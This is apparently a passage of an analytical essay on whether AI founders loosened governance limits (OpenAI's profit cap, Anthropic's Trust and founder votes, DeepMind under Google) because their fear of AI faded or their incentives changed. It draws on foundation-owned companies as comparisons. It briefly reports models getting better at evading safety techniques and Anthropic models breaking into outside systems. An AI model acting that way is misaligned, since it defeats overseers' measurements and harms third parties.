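The Foundation depended on the company for its money. Under the merger agreement, the company had to contribute at least $1.1 million a year for ten years. After that, it had to contribute only while Unilever found the Foundation's work "reasonably acceptable". In July 2026 the Foundation warned that it could not continue without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing it (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December the Foundation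 had said it would close before the year ended. The ice cream business grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026 (Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

Ben & Jerry's still has independent directors on its board and a chief executive who talks about a social mission, but the board no longer seems willing and able to say things its owner dislikes. Founders who protect directors from removal should therefore also stop the owner from rewriting the rules on who may be a director. Anthropic's Trust is better placed here because it owns the share that elects directors, rather than relying on an owner's promise to elect them.

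### Novo Nordisk: a foundation that used its votes

Novo Nordisk descends from two Danish insulin makers founded in the 1920s, each backed by a foundation. The companies and their foundations merged in 1989. The Novo Nordisk Foundation now has about 28% of the company's capital and 77% of its votes. Its purposes are to give the business a stable base and to support science and humanitarian work. Under Danish law, its board can't change these purposes without approval from the state authorities that supervise foundations.

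For decades the Foundation mostly left Novo Nordisk to its managers. Then Eli Lilly overtook Novo Nordisk in the market for weight-loss drugs, and Novo Nordisk's share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, and the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, joined the board as an observer.

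In October the Foundation demanded a much bigger change to the board than the directors would accept. The company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would step down. At a shareholders' meeting on 14 November the Foundation used its votes to elect replacements, with Sørensen as chair.

Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the Foundation won easily. It didn't need outside investors to agree, and no rival employer was offering to hire all the staff at the same pay. The new chair it had chosen, Sørensen, knew the business well because he had run the company for 16 years.

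But the Foundation acted because the company was losing to a competitor, and it wanted faster commercial decisions. The episode shows that a controlling foundation can replace a board, but it doesn't show that a foundation would do so to slow a company down. The change also put the same person in charge of both boards, which reduces the managerial distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found was associated with better performance.

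### Carlsberg: changing the founder's rule

J.C. Jacobsen, who founded the Carlsberg brewery, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and run the brewery's laboratory. He had fallen out with his son Carl, also a brewer, and left the brewery to the Foundation when he died in 1887. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects some of its own members to run the Foundation, and these academics have little to gain personally from selling the brewery.

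For most of the twentieth century, the Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of Carlsberg's capital. This kept the Foundation in control but limited how fast Carlsberg could grow, because the company couldn't issue many new shares unless the Foundation bought half of them. By the 2000s, brewers around the world were merging, and Carlsberg risked becoming too small to compete or having to borrow heavily.

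In 2007 the Carlsberg Foundation, with the authorities' approval, changed its rule to require that it hold at least 25% of Carlsberg's capital and 51% of the votes. The next year Carlsberg and Heineken bought Britain's largest brewer, Scottish & Newcastle, for £7.8 billion. Carlsberg sold about $6 billion of new shares to help pay for its part. The Foundation's share of the capital fell to about 30%, but it kept roughly three-quarters of the votes.

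The Carlsberg Foundation gave up part of its claim to future profits and kept the power to choose the board. OpenAI's nonprofit made a similar trade in 2025, but OpenAI's investors and staff stood to gain a great deal from it, while the Foundation's members had little personal stake in theirs.

### Drift and lawful adaptation

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual departure from its founding purpose. It is easy to confuse with adaptation, in which the people entitled to change the rules do so to preserve that purpose in new conditions. Carlsberg's change looks like adaptation, because the Foundation followed the proper procedure and kept supporting science with money from a larger Carlsberg.

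Legal approval can't settle whether a company has kept its original purpose. Judge Castel's ruling mostly concerned who could sue, so even if Magnum won completely in court, that would not show that Ben & Jerry's had kept its social mission. The Hershey trustees could have sold the company without departing from their trust's purpose, since the proceeds would still have paid for the school. The attorney general preserved the trust's control of Hershey, but that control was only a means to the purpose in the 1909 deed.

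Outsiders assessing an AI company may check only whether its trust or nonprofit still exists, because that is easy to check. They should also ask whether the members of that body still want what the founder wanted, and whether those members could get it if the company's managers objected.

### What carries over to AI companies

Outside enforcers seem to make a difference. Hershey's trustees had to answer to an attorney general and a court, and Danish foundations answer to state supervisors. The Ben & Jerry's directors mostly had to rely on a contract, and a court found that most of them couldn't enforce it on the company's behalf. Anthropic's Trust is closer to Ben & Jerry's than to Hershey in this respect, because only the company and its stockholders can enforce it.

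Income that doesn't depend on new investors also helps these structures last. Novo Nordisk pays for its research from its profits, so its foundation can ignore shareholders who dislike its decisions. Carlsberg's foundation had to change its charter when the company needed new capital. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation relied for funding on the company it was supposed to help hold accountable, and it is closing.

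Leading AI companies need far more money than any of these businesses did, and need it sooner. The Carlsberg Foundation loosened the rule on capital 120 years after the founder's death, whereas OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years. A foundation that meets a few times a year can probably supervise a brewery, but an AI company may train and release several new models between meetings.

The mission is the hardest part of the comparison to carry over to AI companies. A trustee of the Hershey school can visit it and see whether the children are doing well, but a trustee whose job is to prevent a rare disaster gets almost no feedback. Suppose an AI company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and good trustees would halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% with useless trustees and 95% with good ones, so an observer who sees ten such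 years learns almost nothing about whether the trustees are any good.

### Founders who weren't afraid

Hershey, Jacobsen, Cohen and Greenfield all wanted somebody to limit what later owners of their chocolate, beer and ice cream companies could do, and none of them thought their products posed a catastrophic risk. Founders hand companies to foundations because they have no suitable heir, want to avoid a family quarrel, hope to pay less tax, care about a charity or want the company to stay independent after they die. Thomsen and colleagues suggest in a working paper that employees may also be more loyal to a company that nobody can sell.

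These motives make a self-binding structure weaker evidence that an AI founder feared a catastrophe. The Danish experience is a reason to think that founders without that fear accept harsh limits more often than one might guess.

Jacobsen kept his brewery until he died, and Hershey ran his company for decades after giving away most of his stock. By contrast, OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders accepted boards that could dismiss them while they were still building their companies. They did so in the United States, where hardly any founders make such arrangements, so they were not just following local custom. A wish to keep the company out of a relative's hands wouldn't explain their choice, although a wish to recruit idealistic researchers might.

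## Did the founders' beliefs change, or their incentives?

A founder who loosens a limit on their own power may have stopped fearing the technology, but there are at least three other explanations. The founder may be as afraid as ever but no longer think the limit helps. Keeping the limit may have become much more expensive. Or someone with more power may have made the decision instead. Each explanation predicts something different about when and how the limit is loosened.

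| Explanation | When the limit goes | What the founder says about risk | What goes | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe now looks less likely | After reassuring evidence, even if no money is at stake | Lower estimates, in private as well as in public | Safety limits of every kind, including cheap ones | Nothing much |
| The limit doesn't help | After the limit fails or backfires | No change | The part that failed | A different safeguard, perhaps a law that binds everyone |
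| The limit costs too much | When the company needs money or a rival gains on it | No change, though the founder has a motive to sound calmer | The expensive parts | Cheaper limits |
| Someone stronger won | When the founder loses leverage | No change, or silence | Whatever the stronger party disliked | Whatever the stronger party prefers |

A real case can fit more than one row. A founder who needs money has a reason to decide that the limit never helped, and a founder who expects to lose a fight may give in early and call it a change of mind.

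### What a rise in cost does

In the threshold formula, a founder accepts a limit if they put the chance of catastrophe above

p* = (c − b) / (rV)

where, as before, c is the limit's cost, b its side benefit, r the share of the risk it removes and V the loss from a catastrophe. The founder faces much the same sum whenever there is a chance to drop the limit.

With b at 4 and rV at 100, the threshold is 6% when c is 10 and rises to 56% if c rises to 60. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% throughout will adopt the limit when c is 10 and drop it when c reaches 60. Loosening the limit therefore doesn't by itself show that the founder's beliefs changed.

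Any cost above 29 would have led this founder to drop the limit, because it is worth 25 to them in safety and 4 in side benefits. If the cost had stayed at 10, they would have dropped the limit only if their estimate of the danger had fallen below 6%, or if their confidence in the limit had fallen by about three-quarters. They would also drop it if the cost rose to 25 and their estimate of the danger fell to 15%, though neither change would be enough by itself.

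A founder who was never afraid can behave the same way. If the limit brings a side benefit of 12 in recruits and goodwill and has a cost of 10, they adopt it. Once the company is famous and the side benefit has fallen to 8, they drop it.

A founder's decision to drop a limit is stronger evidence that their fear has faded if the incentive to drop it hasn't grown. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% estimate that the founder's fear has faded. If the incentive hasn't changed, perhaps 60% of founders whose fear has faded would drop the limit, compared with 10% of those who are still afraid. Seeing the founder drop it should then raise the observer's estimate to 72%. If the incentive has grown sharply, perhaps 90% of the first group and 75% of the second would drop it, and the estimate should rise only to 34%.

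A company's leaders can also become less worried as a group without any of them changing their minds. If four founders put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 10%, 30% and 40%, their average is about 21%. If the two most worried leave, the average falls to 7.5%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI when Anthropic's founders, and later Sutskever, left.

### OpenAI's case for raising money

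When OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to end the nonprofit's control, its main argument was about money. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined", and that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. In May 2025 Altman told employees in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that serving everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars, at least twenty times the 2019 estimate, and might eventually require trillions.

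The record supports OpenAI's claim about how much money it needed, but it is less clear that the structure was keeping investors away. Fortune (2024) reported that some investors might have declined to invest because of the structure and the cap on profits, but OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history, with both in place. Those investors reportedly expected the structure to change soon, so the round doesn't show that they would have accepted it permanently.

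Under a deal signed in March 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't finished restructuring by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI stood to lose at most $10 billion from SoftBank, since it could have looked for other investors to fill the gap. It had announced the restructuring plan three months before signing, so these terms can't have caused the plan. But by agreeing to them, OpenAI's leaders made it expensive to go back and in effect precommitted to loosening the limits.

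In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, and SoftBank still invested. *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* records that SoftBank paid the last instalment on 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalisation. So the need for capital is a good explanation for dropping the cap, but a much weaker one for trying to end the nonprofit's control. However, OpenAI's leaders may not have known in December 2024 that investors would accept that control.

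OpenAI also complained that the structure didn't let its board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That restriction was the structure's purpose in 2019, so if it frustrates investors, it may be working as its designers intended.

Altman gave a different reason for dropping the cap in his letter of May 2025. He wrote that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but didn't "in a world of many great AGI companies". He was arguing that the cap no longer helps. If the danger was that one company would capture most of the world's wealth, competition reduces that danger and makes the cap less necessary.

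But competition should also have made the cap less costly to keep. An investor who expects many companies to share the profits doesn't expect to earn a hundred times their money from one of them, and so loses little by accepting a cap at that level. Yet OpenAI was also arguing that investors wouldn't accept the cap. By 2026 its valuation was high enough for the earliest investors to have reached a 100-fold limit. Altman's argument is stronger if it is about the terms rivals offer investors. If Anthropic and xAI offered uncapped shares, OpenAI would have to offer them too or pay more for its capital, but then the cost of capital would again be the reason for removing the cap.

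He spoke more plainly in conversation. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that there was "so much more demand to use AI tools than we thought", and that more capital would help with acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do". These are ordinary business reasons that a founder could give however worried they were about AI.

### Altman on equity and control

Altman could have used the restructuring to get shares in OpenAI, but he got none. That is decent evidence that he wasn't motivated by personal greed, though it would be stronger if he had always been open about his interests. The Mendocino Voice reported that at the 2026 trial, Elon Musk's lawyer challenged Altman for telling the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI without disclosing an indirect interest.

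Control is harder to dismiss as a motive. Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Their 2017 emails support this, at least in showing that they objected to Musk having control. But Toner had complained that Altman resisted oversight, and Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Click2Houston (2026) reported. Altman may sincerely believe that nobody should control AGI alone and still dislike being overruled.

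OpenAI's leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control about a year after its board dismissed Altman. That timing is consistent with a wish to escape oversight, but also with a sincere loss of faith in the board. If they had lost faith only in that kind of board, they had good reason to propose a better check in its place, such as an outside body with the power to stop a release. Their December plan included no such check, which is slight evidence that they wanted to escape oversight.

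Some critics thought OpenAI had already dropped its mission in practice. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Axios that since November 2023 OpenAI had led the industry in "subordinating safety concerns and rushing risky technologies to market" (*Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025). If Weissman is right, the board's defeat changed the company's behaviour well before its legal restructuring.

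### Anthropic's case for founder votes

Anthropic's founders went five years without extra votes. The company submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Weinberg and Pau reported that the founders were preparing to take supervoting power for the first time, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* later reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it. The founders asked for the extra votes when public investors were about to get votes of their own. This timing suggests that they were responding to a new threat, and it gives no evidence that they had become less afraid of AI.

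The founders' stated reason, that they are the right stewards of the mission, is only a moderately convincing reason to insulate the company from shareholders. The Trust already elected four of seven directors, so public shareholders could have won at most three seats. Three hostile directors could make trouble, especially while one of the Trust's own seats was empty. But Anthropic could have guarded against that by giving the Trust those seats too, or by selling the public non-voting shares like those Amazon and Google hold. Either choice would have kept public shareholders from electing directors without giving the founders more power.

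Custom probably played a part in it, and the market's record may have too. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed slightly. Given those returns, bankers had little reason to talk the founders out of it.

Anthropic loosened another limit in the year before its listing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires of itself as its models become more capable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that the third version of the policy abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Another is that Anthropic wrote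 a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A founder would say that whether he was giving in to temptation or had learned that the rule was badly drafted.

Anthropic's preferred alternative is more informative. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would let in outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

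The formula shows why a frightened founder might take this position. Suppose stopping alone costs 60, because rivals take the customers, and rV is 100. A founder who puts the risk at 25% values the limit at 29, which is less than it costs, and refuses. If a law stops everyone, the cost might fall to 20 and rV might rise to 200, because rivals would stop the dangerous work too. The same founder now values the limit at 54, which is more than it costs, and supports it. A founder who was no longer afraid would not have this reason to support the law.

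The signature requires nothing of Anthropic until the government acts, though, and large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden smaller ones. Calvin also complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. The company's support for common rules is evidence of continuing worry, but it would be stronger evidence if the company had backed only rules that bound it tightly.

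### Hassabis and influence from inside

DeepMind's founders never loosened a limit of their own. Google let the ethics board lapse and refused to grant DeepMind independence, so Hassabis could only choose whether to stay. Since the talks ended in 2021, he has relied on influence from inside Google. This approach is arguably reasonable, because the 2023 merger put Hassabis, who had worried about the technology for more than a decade, in charge of all of Google's main AI research.

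The visible results look poor, since Google signed its Pentagon contract and moved its weapons-risk testers into its policy arm anyway. Influence of this kind is mostly invisible, so Hassabis may have stopped worse things in private. But he can't show that he did, and neither can anyone else who stays in a powerful job for the sake of influence.

### What the founders said about the danger

Amodei has come closest to giving an estimate that outsiders could track. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Altman and Hassabis have mostly described the risk without numbers. In late July 2026, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The list below pairs such statements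 with what was happening to the governance structures at the time.

| Date | Stated view of the risk | Change in governance |
|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Hassabis warns Musk that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars | Hassabis and his co-founders attach two safety conditions to DeepMind's sale in 2014 |
| November 2015 | Altman privately plans to require board consent for releases that might compromise humanity's safety | OpenAI becomes a nonprofit in December |
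| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all sign the statement on the risk of extinction | Google has just merged DeepMind into a larger unit; Anthropic writes the Trust into its charter that year; OpenAI's board dismisses Altman in November |
| May 2025 | Altman expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude" | OpenAI confirms that the profit cap will go, and removes it in October |
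| July 2026 | Altman speaks of the "need" to slow down; Amodei signs "Pacing the Frontier" | OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed draft listing papers |
| August 2026 | Hassabis writes that AGI feels close; he has also called for a US standards body that year | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive |
| October 2026 | Anthropic warns investors of existential risks; Amodei's range stands at 10% to 25% | Anthropic's founders take 50.1% of general votes in November |

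None of the three founders has publicly said they now think the danger is much smaller. Altman's letter of May 2025 comes closest. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought only "a few trusted people" should have AI, and wrote that he now saw a way for it to empower everyone. But his line about orders of magnitude was about what people would do with the tools OpenAI gave them, and someone could believe it and still fear losing control of a later system.

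Altman also had the most reason to sound cheerful in the letter, because he was explaining to his own staff why OpenAI was removing the cap. His tone was darker in July 2026, nine months after the cap was removed. If his fear faded in 2025, it seems to have come back. OpenAI didn't restore the cap, but that is very weak evidence about his beliefs, because by then investors owned ordinary shares and would have had to agree.

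Amodei's single range of risk estimates runs from modest to severe, so it can't show a trend in his beliefs. When c is 10 in the formula, the threshold is 6%, and his whole range is above it. When c is 20, the threshold rises to 16%, and he would keep the limit at the high end of his range but drop it at the low end.

Actions can partly substitute for numbers as evidence of what founders believe. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September, eleven weeks before the company's shares began trading, that Anthropic had paused some of its training after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic was preparing its largest ever share sale and had obvious reasons not to lose research time. But it also had reasons to look responsible after an embarrassing series of incidents, so the pause suggests that the founders were still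 afraid but doesn't prove it.

### How to read the prospectus

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that people inside the company share this concern. It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it may become worse at measuring how well they are aligned. It also told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

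Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Much of that text has nothing to do with extinction. But Anthropic also admitted that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

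The warning is weak evidence of what the founders believe. American securities law requires companies to tell buyers about serious risks, and shareholders can sue over one that a company knew about and left out, so lawyers tend to include everything. Anthropic had a particular reason to include this risk, because its chief executive had already publicly estimated a double-digit percentage chance of disaster. Suppose 98% of frightened founders in that position would have included the warning, and 90% of unafraid ones. Reading it should then raise a 50% estimate that the founders are frightened to only about 52%.

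The sale itself gave Anthropic a reason to play down the risk. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought Anthropic was understating both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If so, investors got a calmer account than the founders would give in private. The warning didn't hurt the sale. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. A warning that does the company no harm is weak evidence of what its founders believe, however alarming the wording.

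### The charge of self-serving reasoning

Critics of these companies often suspect that incentives changed the founders' beliefs, a charge that doesn't fit neatly under any one of the four explanations. On this view, a founder who needs $100 billion comes to believe that the cap was a mistake, and one about to face shareholders comes to believe that founders make the best stewards. This can happen without anyone lying, because people easily believe what suits them.

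The best reply is that a safe company with no money has no influence. OpenAI argues that its mission requires building AGI, which requires investors. Amodei argues that Anthropic can influence other companies by example. He told Calvin that Anthropic has always tried to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible development is possible, which raises the standard for everybody. He argued that this works far better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. Anthropic had made the point more crudely in a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that comment better.

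The reply deserves to be taken seriously, and the formula can include it. Let s be the share of the risk that the limit adds by making the company less influential. The founder now accepts the limit if

p·(r − s)·V + b > c

If V is 1,000, r is 10%, s is 8%, b is 4 and c is 10, a founder who puts the risk at 25% now values the limit at 9 instead of 29. That is less than c, so the founder drops the limit. If s is above 10%, the limit does more harm than good, and founders who are more afraid are keener to drop it.

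If the founders are right about the value of influence, loosening a limit could even be a sign that they fear the risks, which makes their beliefs hard to infer from their decisions. The argument is also a problem for the founders because it has no natural stopping point. It justified starting a laboratory, then taking investment, then removing a cap, and it would justify releasing a model slightly too early. A founder who takes the argument seriously should be able to name in advance a limit they would keep even if it meant losing the lead. Anthropic's old commitment to stop on its own was such a limit.

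Amodei answered the charge by listing things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, filtering out dangerous biology, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and fighting the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that these had hurt Anthropic considerably, but thought other considerations had forced the decision in several cases. The dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest to explain as disguised self-interest. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in September an appeals court upheld the company's designation as a national security risk.

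The evidence that a company at the frontier can influence its rivals is weaker. When Altman defended the new structure in May 2025, he wrote that public benefit corporations had become standard at other laboratories "like Anthropic and X.ai". xAI had quietly dropped that status a year earlier, which Altman probably didn't know. Anthropic's example did have some effect, but the part that spread was the easiest to adopt, and none of its main rivals is known to have copied the Trust.

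Anthropic also wasn't short of money by the time its founders took their votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had promised to spend far more than that on computing, so it still needed investors. But because it could sell $81 billion of nearly voteless shares, it had some room to choose what else went into the charter.

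### Which explanation fits which company

Google's power over DeepMind explains nearly everything that happened to the company's governance up to 2021. Google owned DeepMind, wanted a return, and refused to give up control. Hassabis's later conduct is more ambiguous. The best evidence will be what he asks for the next time Google needs something from him. If he asks for outside oversight with real powers, as he did in 2013, he probably never stopped wanting it.

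OpenAI's changes need two explanations. Rising costs account well for the end of the profit cap, since the company's capital needs had grown at least twentyfold and its investors wanted ordinary shares. They don't account well for the attempt to end the nonprofit's control, which investors turned out not to need. The remaining possible explanations are that leaders lost faith in the board after November 2023, that they wanted to escape oversight, or that those who stayed had become less afraid of AI. Private messages from 2024 would best help distinguish these, just as the lawsuit's emails helped for 2015 to 2018. Without such messages, OpenAI's own stock market listing will be a test. Its safety committee can halt a release, a power that barely constrains the company until someone uses it. If the leaders try to weaken the committee when investors haven't asked them to, the need to raise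 capital can't be the reason.

Anthropic's founders show the least sign of having become less worried about AI risk. They signed the call for a slowdown and accepted losses over several of their positions. Competition and the losses that stopping would bring explain the weaker scaling policy fairly well. That explanation can be tested directly if a law or treaty ever binds Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic would then lose less by stopping, and founders who gave up the commitment only because of those losses should be willing to restore it.

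The founders' votes are different because the founders would have lost little by keeping the old arrangement. Most likely, they had always trusted themselves more than they trusted shareholders or trustees, and the listing was the first time it mattered. A serious disagreement with the Trust would test this. If the trustees tried to replace the designated director and the founders used the nominating committee to stop them, it would be hard to believe that the votes were only a defence against Wall Street.
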